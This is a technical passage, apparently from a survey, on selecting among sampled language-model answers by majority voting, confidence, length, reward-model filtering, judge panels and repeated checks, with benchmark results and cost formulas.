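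The system failed on 118 issues, and for 105 of them none of the eight patches was correct, so a better selector could have solved at most 13 more. The main obstacle was therefore generating a correct patch. On HumanEval, it was that the tests accepted wrong programs, which more samples could not fix.

Selection was less successful with other models. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a simpler procedure, a tournament with three votes per comparison and no critic, to choose among eight patches per issue from each of four models.

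| Model that wrote the patches | Average single attempt | After selection | Coverage (K = 8) | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the weakest of the four models with one attempt, but after selection it scored slightly higher than a single attempt by Qwen3.6-27B. Gemma-4-31B started a little higher than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but after selection it was still more than five points behind Qwen3.6-27B's single attempt. Both had enough coverage to catch up, and Gemma-4-31B's was well above the 66.4% it needed.

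Giving the judge more information can help. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B judged patches from its own pool. With the same candidates, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 69.6% when it could see the repository as well as the patches.

Selection raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on hard MATH problems from 48.8% to 71.2%, with coverage of 75.0%. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, is a smaller but newer model, and judging used 98% of all tokens, so some of the gain may come from the judge solving the problems itself.

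GPT-5.4 nano's tie with Claude Opus 4.5 also depends on what counts as correct. If Stroebl and colleagues had graded programs with the original HumanEval tests, they would have missed the difference between weak and strong models that the extended tests revealed. The SWE-bench experiment doesn't use the same tests for selection and grading, but patches that maintainers would reject can still pass its hidden tests, as METR found. GPT-5.4 nano and Claude could therefore have the same score and still differ in how many of their patches a project would accept.

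## When does choosing without a verifier mislead?

A system with no tests, judge or proof checker can still compare the candidates and submit the most common answer, the one the model was most confident in, or the one with the shortest reasoning. The most common answer is often a good choice. But if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the correct one, drawing more candidates eventually makes that choice more likely to be wrong.

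Majority voting, also called *self-consistency*, means submitting the most common answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early success in which voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this holds only for some tasks.

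### The limit on voting

Let q(a) be the probability that a single candidate gives the answer a. By the law of large numbers, the share of candidates giving that answer approaches q(a) as K grows. If one answer has a higher probability than all the others, its share eventually exceeds theirs, and the vote settles on it. Voting accuracy on the task then approaches 1 if this answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging over tasks gives the limit that Bay and Yearick prove:

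limit of voting accuracy = share of tasks on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

As the number of samples grows, coverage approaches 1 on any task with a solve rate above zero. But if one particular wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, voting accuracy on the same task approaches 0.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time. In one version of the task, it gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and the remaining candidates all give different wrong answers. In the other version, it gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. The values in the table are calculated, with ties broken at random.

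| K | Coverage | Voting, one wrong answer at 40% | Voting, seven wrong answers at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.12 | above 0.99 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | below 0.001 | above 0.99 |

The solve rate and coverage are the same in both versions, so neither can be used to predict whether voting will work. In the first version, accuracy rises before it falls, because a few votes eliminate the scattered wrong answers but don't separate the two most common answers. A trial with five or ten candidates would suggest that voting helps.

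How fast the vote settles depends on the gap between the two leading answers. If their probabilities are p and q, with q the larger, the expected difference in votes grows as K(q − p), while its random variation grows only as √K. The vote reliably picks the more probable answer, right or wrong, once K is several times (p + q)/(q − p)². That ratio is 70 in the first version and 10 in the second.

Bay and Yearick suggest a different guide to when to stop sampling, the *effective number of answers*, 1/Σq(a)², which is about 4 in the first version and 6 in the second. Stopping that early would avoid the decline in the first version but give up more than half of the achievable accuracy in the second. The effective number measures how widely the answers spread, not how close the top two are.

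### How much voting recovers

The first three rows of the next table come from Bay and Yearick, who used 10,000 stored answers per GSM8K problem and 256 per MATH-500 problem. The last two come from Sunkaraneni and colleagues, who used eight per problem. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K questions.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Voting | Coverage | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
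| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM-Plus | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Hard MATH problems | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 37% |

These are respectable gains for a rule that needs no verifier. Several of the model judges described earlier recovered less of the gap, though on other tasks.

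On MATH-500, voting accuracy barely changed beyond about 64 samples, while coverage kept rising. Llama-3.2-1B answered only 20% of the problems correctly in more than half of its samples, so most of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong. On those problems, the wrong answers were scattered enough that the correct answer won with a minority of the votes.

No selector can correct a wrong majority vote if none of the sampled responses is correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports results for three models on 150 questions, with 16 responses to each. The vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct response was available 43% of the time. In the other 57% of those cases, the system would have needed new responses.

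### Gains on average, losses on most tasks

With enough samples, voting beats a single attempt on a benchmark if the share of tasks whose most likely answer is correct exceeds the average solve rate. This can happen even if voting lowers accuracy on most tasks. A task with a solve rate of 0.3 gains 0.7 if the correct answer is the most likely one and loses 0.3 if it is not, so gains on a minority of tasks can outweigh losses on the rest.

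*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports this pattern on the full 198-question GPQA-Diamond benchmark. Voting over 64 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, voting raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because random guessing would score 25%.

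Multiple-choice questions are a difficult case for voting. With four options, all the errors fall on three wrong answers, and GPQA uses wrong options chosen to look plausible.

Bahuguna tried using agreement among the first eight samples to decide which questions needed a full vote. If at least 75% of them agreed, the system submitted their answer. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 samples. This saved more than a third of the samples for Qwen but left accuracy at 36.8%. High agreement was a poor sign of correctness on these questions. When at least 75% of all Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was correct 52.5% of the time. At the same level of agreement, Llama's answer was correct 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its samples agreed least.

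Both models are small and do not produce long chains of reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models. On each of five benchmarks, Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

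A wrong answer is thus more likely to win the vote on problems that are hard for a reasoning model, but there are fewer of these problems. With reasoning on, 13.6% of problems had at most three correct samples out of eight, compared with 36.9% with reasoning off. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting removed about a quarter of the single-attempt errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

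Repeated errors also occur in much stronger models. Bahuguna cites tests in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions correctly about 90% of the time. In 60% of their errors, they gave consistent answers to at least 80% of the reworded versions of the question.

### Why coverage cannot identify the correct answer

Voting works only if the correct answer appears more often than any other answer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that no rule using only the candidates can find the correct answer on every task where coverage is high.

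Suppose a task has M possible answers, all correct except one, and a model produces each answer equally often. The samples then look the same whichever answer is wrong. To do better than chance at choosing between answers i and j, a selector must pick j more than half the time when i is wrong, and i more than half the time when j is wrong. But it has the same evidence in both cases, so its probability of picking each answer doesn't change, and the two probabilities cannot both exceed one half.

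The argument also applies if only one of the M answers is correct. With ten equally likely answers and 50 candidates, coverage is 0.995. Any rule that uses only the candidates is right 10% of the time, averaged over the ten possibilities for the correct answer. More sampling raises coverage but provides no information about which answer is correct.

Real models are usually better than this, because training makes them more likely to give correct answers than any particular wrong one. Whether this holds depends on the model and the tasks, so it has to be checked. If it doesn't hold, the system needs another source of information, such as a test result or a judge with some knowledge of the problem.

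### The model's own confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so measuring its confidence takes little compute. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes scores based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote from scores based on the whole distribution over possible next words. Researchers can also measure confidence by asking the model whether its answer is true, or by training a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the model's internal activations.

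A confidence score can be accurate overall and still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Suppose a model is 90% confident in all its answers to easy questions and 40% confident in all its answers to hard ones. The score shows which questions the model probably got right, but it can't help choose which answer to submit because all answers to the same question have the same score.

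*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar result with a probe on factual questions. Submitting the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as voting, and its accuracy was far below coverage. For a Qwen model, the probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question 65% of the time, no better than ranking them by frequency. By the formula for two candidates, 2 · AUC − 1, an AUC of 0.65 recovers about 30% of the oracle gap.

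Bahuguna measured Qwen2.5-7B's confidence as it wrote the letter of its chosen option, using the log-odds of that letter against the best alternative. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones scored above 10, so confidence carried some information about correctness. Among samples for the same question, there was no clear difference. Correct samples scored above 10 less often than wrong ones by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference (correct minus wrong) from −5.0 to 2.2.

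Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically assigned odds of hundreds of millions to one in favor of the letter it wrote. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter. Averaging confidence over the whole response did not help either, because the answer was one of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

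Choosing the answers a model rates highest can be less accurate than ignoring its ratings. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), a small Qwen3 model judged whether its own answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, were true. The quarter of answers it rated highest were correct 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. The paper presents this as a result for one small model sampled at a high temperature, not as a general rule.

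Confidence can also be used to weight votes. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) argues that this is safer than submitting the single most confident answer, since one outlier cannot decide a vote by itself. But weighting may not improve on an ordinary vote. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for multiple comparisons. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high answer probability indicated a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

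Signals taken from the reasoning itself look more promising. Bahuguna cites a 2026 experiment in which Iwase and colleagues cut off chains of reasoning partway and had the model finish them again. Correct chains led back to the same answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Within a problem, the signal ranked correct chains above wrong ones 54% to 80% of the time. This method requires generating extra tokens, so a fair comparison would give plain voting the same number of extra tokens.

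### Length and other surface features

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) compared voting, confidence and length as ways to choose among the same candidates. A small Qwen3 model produced 32 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to reach a target. The table includes only problems with both correct and wrong candidates. The learned verifier in the last row is a second model that Korman trained on correct and wrong solutions.

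| Selector | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Highest confidence | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Most common answer | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Learned verifier | 96.9% | 76.5% |

Choosing the shortest reasoning beat the vote by more than 11 points on Countdown but lost to it by more than 5 points on GSM8K. Length is informative on Countdown because the model tries one combination after another, so a long attempt often means it has not found a solution. Choosing by confidence matched the vote on Countdown but was no better than choosing at random on GSM8K.

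Korman also reported results for the problems on which fewer than half of the candidates were correct, but only for voting, random choice and the learned verifier. On GSM8K, voting was right on 19.3% of these problems and random choice on 21.7%, a difference of about three problems out of 141. On Countdown, voting was right on 38.8% and random choice on 19.6%.

Korman writes that voting can do no better than random on such problems by construction, but the Countdown result contradicts this. A correct answer can be the most common with only a minority of the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another, as in the example with seven wrong answers. The learned verifier did much better than voting on these problems, with 92.9% on Countdown and 38.3% on GSM8K.

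Length can be more or less useful even when the task stays the same. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tried simple rules on the SWE-bench patches from the four models described earlier.

| Rule | GPT-5.4 nano | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 68.4% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Shortest patch | 69.4% | 65.4% | 29.4% | 62.8% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 70.0% | 67.4% | 57.4% | 62.6% |

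Choosing the shortest patch gained almost 7 points with Gemma-4-31B and lost more than 24 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A short patch may be a precise fix from one model and an abandoned attempt from another.

The last row adapts voting to answers that seldom match exactly. Two correct patches may differ in every line, so the rule picks the patch whose text is most similar to the rest. It was the only one of these simple rules to beat random choice for all four models, by 1 to 7 points. With Gemma's patches, it even beat the model judge, which reached 61.0%.

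### Combining votes with scores

Voting fails when a wrong answer is common, and choosing the highest reward-model score can fail when a wrong answer is rare but overrated. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, use each signal to limit the errors of the other. The method has three steps:

1. Draw K candidates and count how often each answer occurs.
2. Discard every answer whose share is below a threshold α.
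3. Submit the remaining answer with the highest reward-model score.

In the example with a wrong answer at 40%, a threshold of 20% would leave only that answer and the correct one when K is large. The reward model would then only have to score the correct answer above the wrong one.

The filter works because a reward model with a low average error cannot be badly wrong about a common answer. Let ε² be the mean squared error of its scores over the model's candidates. An answer with probability q(a) contributes q(a) times its own squared error to this mean, so

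error on answer a ≤ √(ε²/q(a)).

With ε² = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, the score of an answer with a probability of 0.3 can be off by at most 0.18. For an answer with a probability of 0.001, the bound is above 3, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. Rare answers can therefore have very inaccurate scores, and a larger K makes drawing one more likely.

Di and colleagues use this to bound the expected loss in quality compared with submitting the correct answer. If the correct answer has probability p and the threshold is 3p/4, then

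loss ≤ (score error on the correct answer) + O(√(ε²/p)) + O((1/p) · e^(−Kp/32)).

Only the last term depends on K, and it shrinks as K grows. Choosing the top score without the filter has a worst-case loss that grows with √(Kε²) until it reaches a constant. Voting can fail at any large K, even if the votes are weighted by perfect scores, because the wrong answers may be too common. There is also a proof that no method can improve on the filtered method's worst-case bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

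They tested the method on MATH-500 with 500 candidates per problem from Qwen3-4B and a reward model specialized in mathematics.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest score, no threshold | 83.6% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.003 | 86.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 86.8% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 87.4% |
| Most common answer | 86.4% |

With 500 candidates, a threshold of 0.003 removes only the answers that occur once, which recovers 2.4 points of accuracy. The best threshold beat voting by only one point, or five problems, and the researchers compared thresholds on the same problems they used to report accuracy. On harder competition problems, accuracy under the highest-score rule tended to fall as K grew from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority beat both other rules from K = 200 onwards.

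The method cannot help when the correct answer is rarer than the threshold, because the filter discards it. The ideal threshold depends on p, which varies between tasks and is unknown for a new one. A low threshold also has no effect when K is small. For example, with 100 candidates and α = 0.01, an answer that occurs only once passes.

### How to test a rule before relying on it

Without labelled tasks, a team can find out only whether a vote has settled, by splitting the candidates in half and checking whether both halves produce the same winner. In the example with a wrong answer at 40%, the halves would agree at K = 1,000 and both be wrong.

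Testing whether a rule picks correct answers requires a sample of tasks with known answers, similar to those the system will face. The same model must attempt them with the same settings. If accuracy is near 45%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 5 with 400.

| Rule | What to measure | When to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Share of tasks on which it is correct, at the planned K | The share is clearly above the average solve rate |
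| Highest confidence | How often a correct candidate outscores a wrong one for the same task | Clearly more than half the time, and selection beats the vote |
| Shortest candidate | How often a correct candidate is shorter than a wrong one for the same task | Clearly more than half the time, with a new test for every new model |
| Best-of-Majority | How often the correct answer passes the threshold, and accuracy after scoring | The correct answer usually passes, and accuracy beats both the vote and the top score on tasks not used to set the threshold |
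| Abstaining when agreement is low | Precision at each level of agreement | Precision is high enough above the chosen level |

To decide when to abstain, a system only needs confidence scores that rank questions against one another. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a vote over four samples was correct on 62 of 100 questions. A regression then ranked the votes by seven signals that take little compute, including the winner's share, the length of the responses and agreement with a verifier's choice. Of the 50 highest-ranked votes, 47 were correct. Answering only those questions would have raised precision from 62% to 94% but lowered accuracy over all 100 questions to 47%. The ranking was fitted and tested on the same 100 questions through cross-validation, so the result needs confirmation on new ones. Bahuguna's results on GPQA-Diamond are a reason to repeat the test for each kind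 of task, since answering only when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed would have given a precision of 52.5%.

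## Does it help to ask more judges, or to ask again?

Extra verdicts help a lot when their errors are independent. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong candidates, so τ = 0.8 and f = 0.2. A majority of three independent verdicts accepts a correct candidate with probability 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896, and a wrong one with probability 0.104.

| Rule | τ | f | τ/f | Ceiling at p = 0.1 |
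|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Majority of three | 0.896 | 0.104 | 8.6 | 0.49 |
| Majority of nine | 0.980 | 0.020 | 50 | 0.85 |
| All three must accept | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 0.88 |

In practice, verdicts on the same candidate are correlated, because an answer that fools one judge tends to fool others. In an extreme case with f = 0.2, one wrong answer in five fools every judge and the rest fool none, so a majority vote of nine judges still accepts 20% of wrong answers.

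### How many independent judges a panel is worth

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their verdicts varies as much as the average of

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Weighting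 the real judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since the sample included many sentences on which people disagreed.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which models pick the better of two responses. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of only about 0.2.

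Frontier and small models shared few errors, so a mixed panel of eleven had the highest effective number, 3.8. But its majority vote was right less often on RewardBench than that of the three frontier models, 91.5% of the time against 93.3%, even though the frontier panel's effective number was only 1.4. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A panel of weaker judges can have more independent errors because it makes more errors, so the effective number alone is a poor basis for choosing a panel.

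### When a majority lowers the ceiling

Iyengar describes each candidate by a propensity q, the probability that one judge call accepts it. Given q, the calls are independent. Correct and wrong candidates have separate distributions of q, whose means are the single-call rates τ and f, respectively.

As the number of calls grows, a majority vote accepts almost every candidate with q above one half and rejects almost every candidate with q below it. This removes wrong answers that only a minority of calls accept, but it almost always accepts those that most calls accept.

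Let τ_k and f_k be the acceptance rates of a majority of k calls. From the success formula, the odds that an accepted candidate is correct are

p/(1 − p) · τ_k/f_k.

Compared with a single call, k calls therefore lower the precision ceiling exactly when

f_k/f_1 > τ_k/τ_1.

In words, the majority must multiply false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. A rise in false acceptances alone is not enough, as two of Iyengar's examples show. In both, p = 0.4, and 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 while the rest have q = 0.05. In the first example, 90% of correct answers convince every judge and 10% convince none. In the second, every correct answer has q = 0.6. The values for nine calls are calculated from the same model.

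| | One call | Nine calls | Unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, both examples | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Correct answers accepted, first example | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ceiling, first example | 0.561 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Correct answers accepted, second example | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Ceiling, second example | 0.460 | 0.461 | 0.526 |

In the first example, correct answers can't benefit from the extra calls, because the judges already agree about those answers. In the second, correct answers gain more than wrong ones, but nine calls produce almost none of the eventual improvement.

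### Eight judges on two benchmarks

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts released with *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written 100 answers to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 646 GPQA questions, and eight language models had judged the answers. Each simulated call went to one of the eight judges at random.

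| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks on which the ceiling fell or rose | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling | about 0.72 both times | 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 points at K = 4, 16 and 64 |

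On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Besides correlation, another obstacle was that a single call accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, and a majority vote cannot reduce a false acceptance rate above one half even if the judges err independently. The judges also accepted 93.1% of correct answers on the first call, so there was little room to raise that rate.

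On GPQA, the benefit grew with K because false acceptances matter more when there are more candidates. The gains were still only about half the 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points forecast from the judges' pooled error rates. The judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, which the pooled rates didn't reflect. When Iyengar kept each question's candidates and verdicts together, the forecast was within 0.2 points of every measured gain.

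### Weighting weak verifiers

A system can give more weight to reliable verifiers instead of giving each verifier one vote. Weaver (Saad-Falcon et al.) does this with 33 reward models and model judges. As before, a verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by τ/f, and its rejection multiplies them by (1 − τ)/(1 − f). An acceptance from the verifier in the earlier examples, with τ/f = 18, therefore counts far more than one from a lenient verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.6, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Weaver submits the candidate with the highest odds.

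Weaver estimates these rates mostly without labelled answers. If the average solve rate is π and two verifiers err independently, the share of candidates that both accept is

πτ₁τ₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂.

A verifier's acceptance rate is πτ + (1 − π)f, where π is the share of candidates that are correct, and τ and f are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and incorrect candidates. Weaver measures the acceptance rates of every verifier and every pair of verifiers, then fits τ and f to these rates. A small labelled set, about 1% of the questions, supplies π and the thresholds that turn scores into verdicts. Weaver also drops verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything when that doesn't match π.

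The method assumes that verifiers make independent errors, both when it estimates their accuracy and when it combines their verdicts. Shared mistakes make two verifiers agree more often, which can inflate their estimated accuracy. The final step then counts their matching verdicts as separate evidence.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report strong results with 100 candidates per question, but choosing answers by a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models' scores did worse than a single attempt on both benchmarks.

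| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote among answers | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Iyengar used Weaver's released scores to pick the top-scored answer from 4 to 64 candidates. This gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, well above the roughly 81% from the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, no better than a random candidate and below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

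This is partly because GPQA questions have fewer correct candidates. On MATH-500, the model solves 61% of problems more than nine times out of ten, so there are few wrong answers that could be overrated and selected. On 37% of GPQA questions, at most one candidate in ten is correct, so a correct candidate has to outscore many wrong ones to be selected.

That doesn't explain why Saad-Falcon and colleagues reached 72.1% on the same benchmark. Their tests show that the GPQA result is sensitive to the verifier settings. It fell to 52.0% when they kept every verifier, and also when they used a default threshold of 0.5, while MATH-500 stayed at 88% or higher. The released scores may reflect less suitable settings, but this is a guess.

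### Requiring every check to pass

Model judges often accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and cites one judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong MATH-500 answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Running the checks in series and submitting only a candidate that passes them all is stricter than taking a majority vote. If errors are independent, each further check a candidate passes multiplies its odds of being correct by another factor of τ/f.

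Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how much repeated checks help when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose that a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, and that each wrong answer's chance of being accepted is drawn from a Beta distribution. The first check removes 70% of wrong answers. Those that remain are more convincing on average, so the second check removes only 49% of them, and the tenth removes only 14% of those that reach it.

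The table shows precision when half of the candidates are correct. In the last column, the check also rejects a third of correct answers on average, and is more likely to reject some than others. The values for 20 checks in the first two columns of results are calculated from Han's formulas.

| Checks | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Correlated errors and false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
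| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 98.2% | 75.1% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | 99.4% | 62.3% |

Assuming that checks are independent understates the share of wrong answers about 3,000-fold after ten checks. Precision also has a limit below 100% if some wrong answers pass the check every time. If 10% of them do, precision cannot exceed 90.9% at a solve rate of 0.5, or 52.6% at 0.1.

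The decline in the last column follows from the condition for majorities, which applies to any rule for combining verdicts. With five checks, 18% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones pass. With twenty, 1.0% and 0.6% pass, so the ratio of the two rates falls from 3.7 to 1.7. Precision eventually falls if more wrong answers than correct ones almost always pass.

Han argues that when a system keeps generating candidates until one passes, false rejections only add time. Under the success formula, this is true only if no wrong answer can pass. At a solve rate of 0.5, false rejections lower the precision after five checks from 95.3% to 78.7%, even with an unlimited supply of candidates.

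Two verdicts on each of a set of known wrong answers are enough to estimate the correlation. If m₁ is the share of single verdicts that accept and m₂ is the share of answers accepted both times, then

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)).

If one verdict accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time (m₁ = 0.30) and two verdicts both accept it 15.3% of the time (m₂ = 0.153), their correlation ρ is 0.3. Independent verdicts would both accept only 9% of the time. The wrong answers used for this estimate must come from the model that the system will use. Estimating the limit on precision takes many more verdicts than estimating ρ. Han tested the method only on simulated data, where five verdicts per answer could hardly distinguish answers that always pass from answers that pass 97% of the time. When the correlation is high, Han recommends a different kind of check, such as running the code, over more verdicts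 of the same kind.

### Averaging many verdicts

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports the clearest success for repeated judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 200 candidates per question and judged each one up to 50 times. For each verdict, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and searched it for errors. The system submitted the candidate with the highest share of favourable verdicts. If the three best candidates scored within 5% of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, looking for where they diverged.

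| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote among answers | Repeated judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

These are single runs, and the lead on MATH is small. Accuracy rose most when Zhao and colleagues increased both the number of candidates and the number of verdicts. On one AIME problem, only one of 200 candidates was correct, and 124 gave the same wrong answer. The verdicts on the correct candidate were 98% favourable, while those on each of the 124 were at most 36% favourable.

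Ranking answers by their share of favourable verdicts keeps information that a majority vote discards. Suppose a judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. With many verdicts, a majority vote accepts both. Ranking puts the correct answer first 60% of the time with one verdict each, counting ties as half, and more than 99% of the time with 50 each. If the judge accepted the wrong answer more often than the correct one, the extra verdicts would make the wrong choice nearly certain.

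More candidates can also make judging easier. Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions with at least one correct candidate and found that accuracy still rose with K. They attribute this to a better chance that one of the correct solutions is clearly written and free of minor errors, and so easier to verify.

Comparing candidates directly provided information that repeatedly judging each one separately did not. Without the comparisons, the system solved 457 MATH problems, fewer than the majority vote did. The three best candidates for a problem received nearly 90% favourable verdicts on average, so the verdicts did little to distinguish them.

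Kwok and colleagues tested repetition alone with their judge, which compares pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%. By the formula for two candidates, that raises the share of the oracle gap recovered from 49% to 55%. Most of the improvement came from the first few repetitions, because averaging removes random variation but not a consistent preference for the wrong attempt.

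Kwok and colleagues also improved accuracy by having the judge assess separately whether an attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs showed errors. The judge ranked 75.2–76.4% of pairs correctly using any one criterion and 78.3% using all three.

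## What does checking cost, and how should a budget be split?

Suppose a candidate costs $0.10 to generate and $1 to check. With a solve rate of 0.1 and the verifier from the earlier examples (τ = 0.9, f = 0.05), each correct accepted answer costs $12.22. If generation became free, that cost would fall only to $11.11.

### The cost of a correct answer

Let g be the cost of generating a candidate and v the cost of checking it. If the system checks every candidate, each one costs g + v and has a probability τp of being both correct and accepted. It therefore takes 1/(τp) candidates on average to get one such answer, and

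cost per correct accepted answer = (g + v) / (τp).

Each candidate also has a probability f(1 − p) of being wrong and accepted, which gives

wrong acceptances per correct one = f(1 − p) / (τp).

In the example, the system accepts one wrong answer for every two correct ones. On a task with p = 0.01, it accepts 5.5 wrong answers for every correct one, and each correct answer costs $122.

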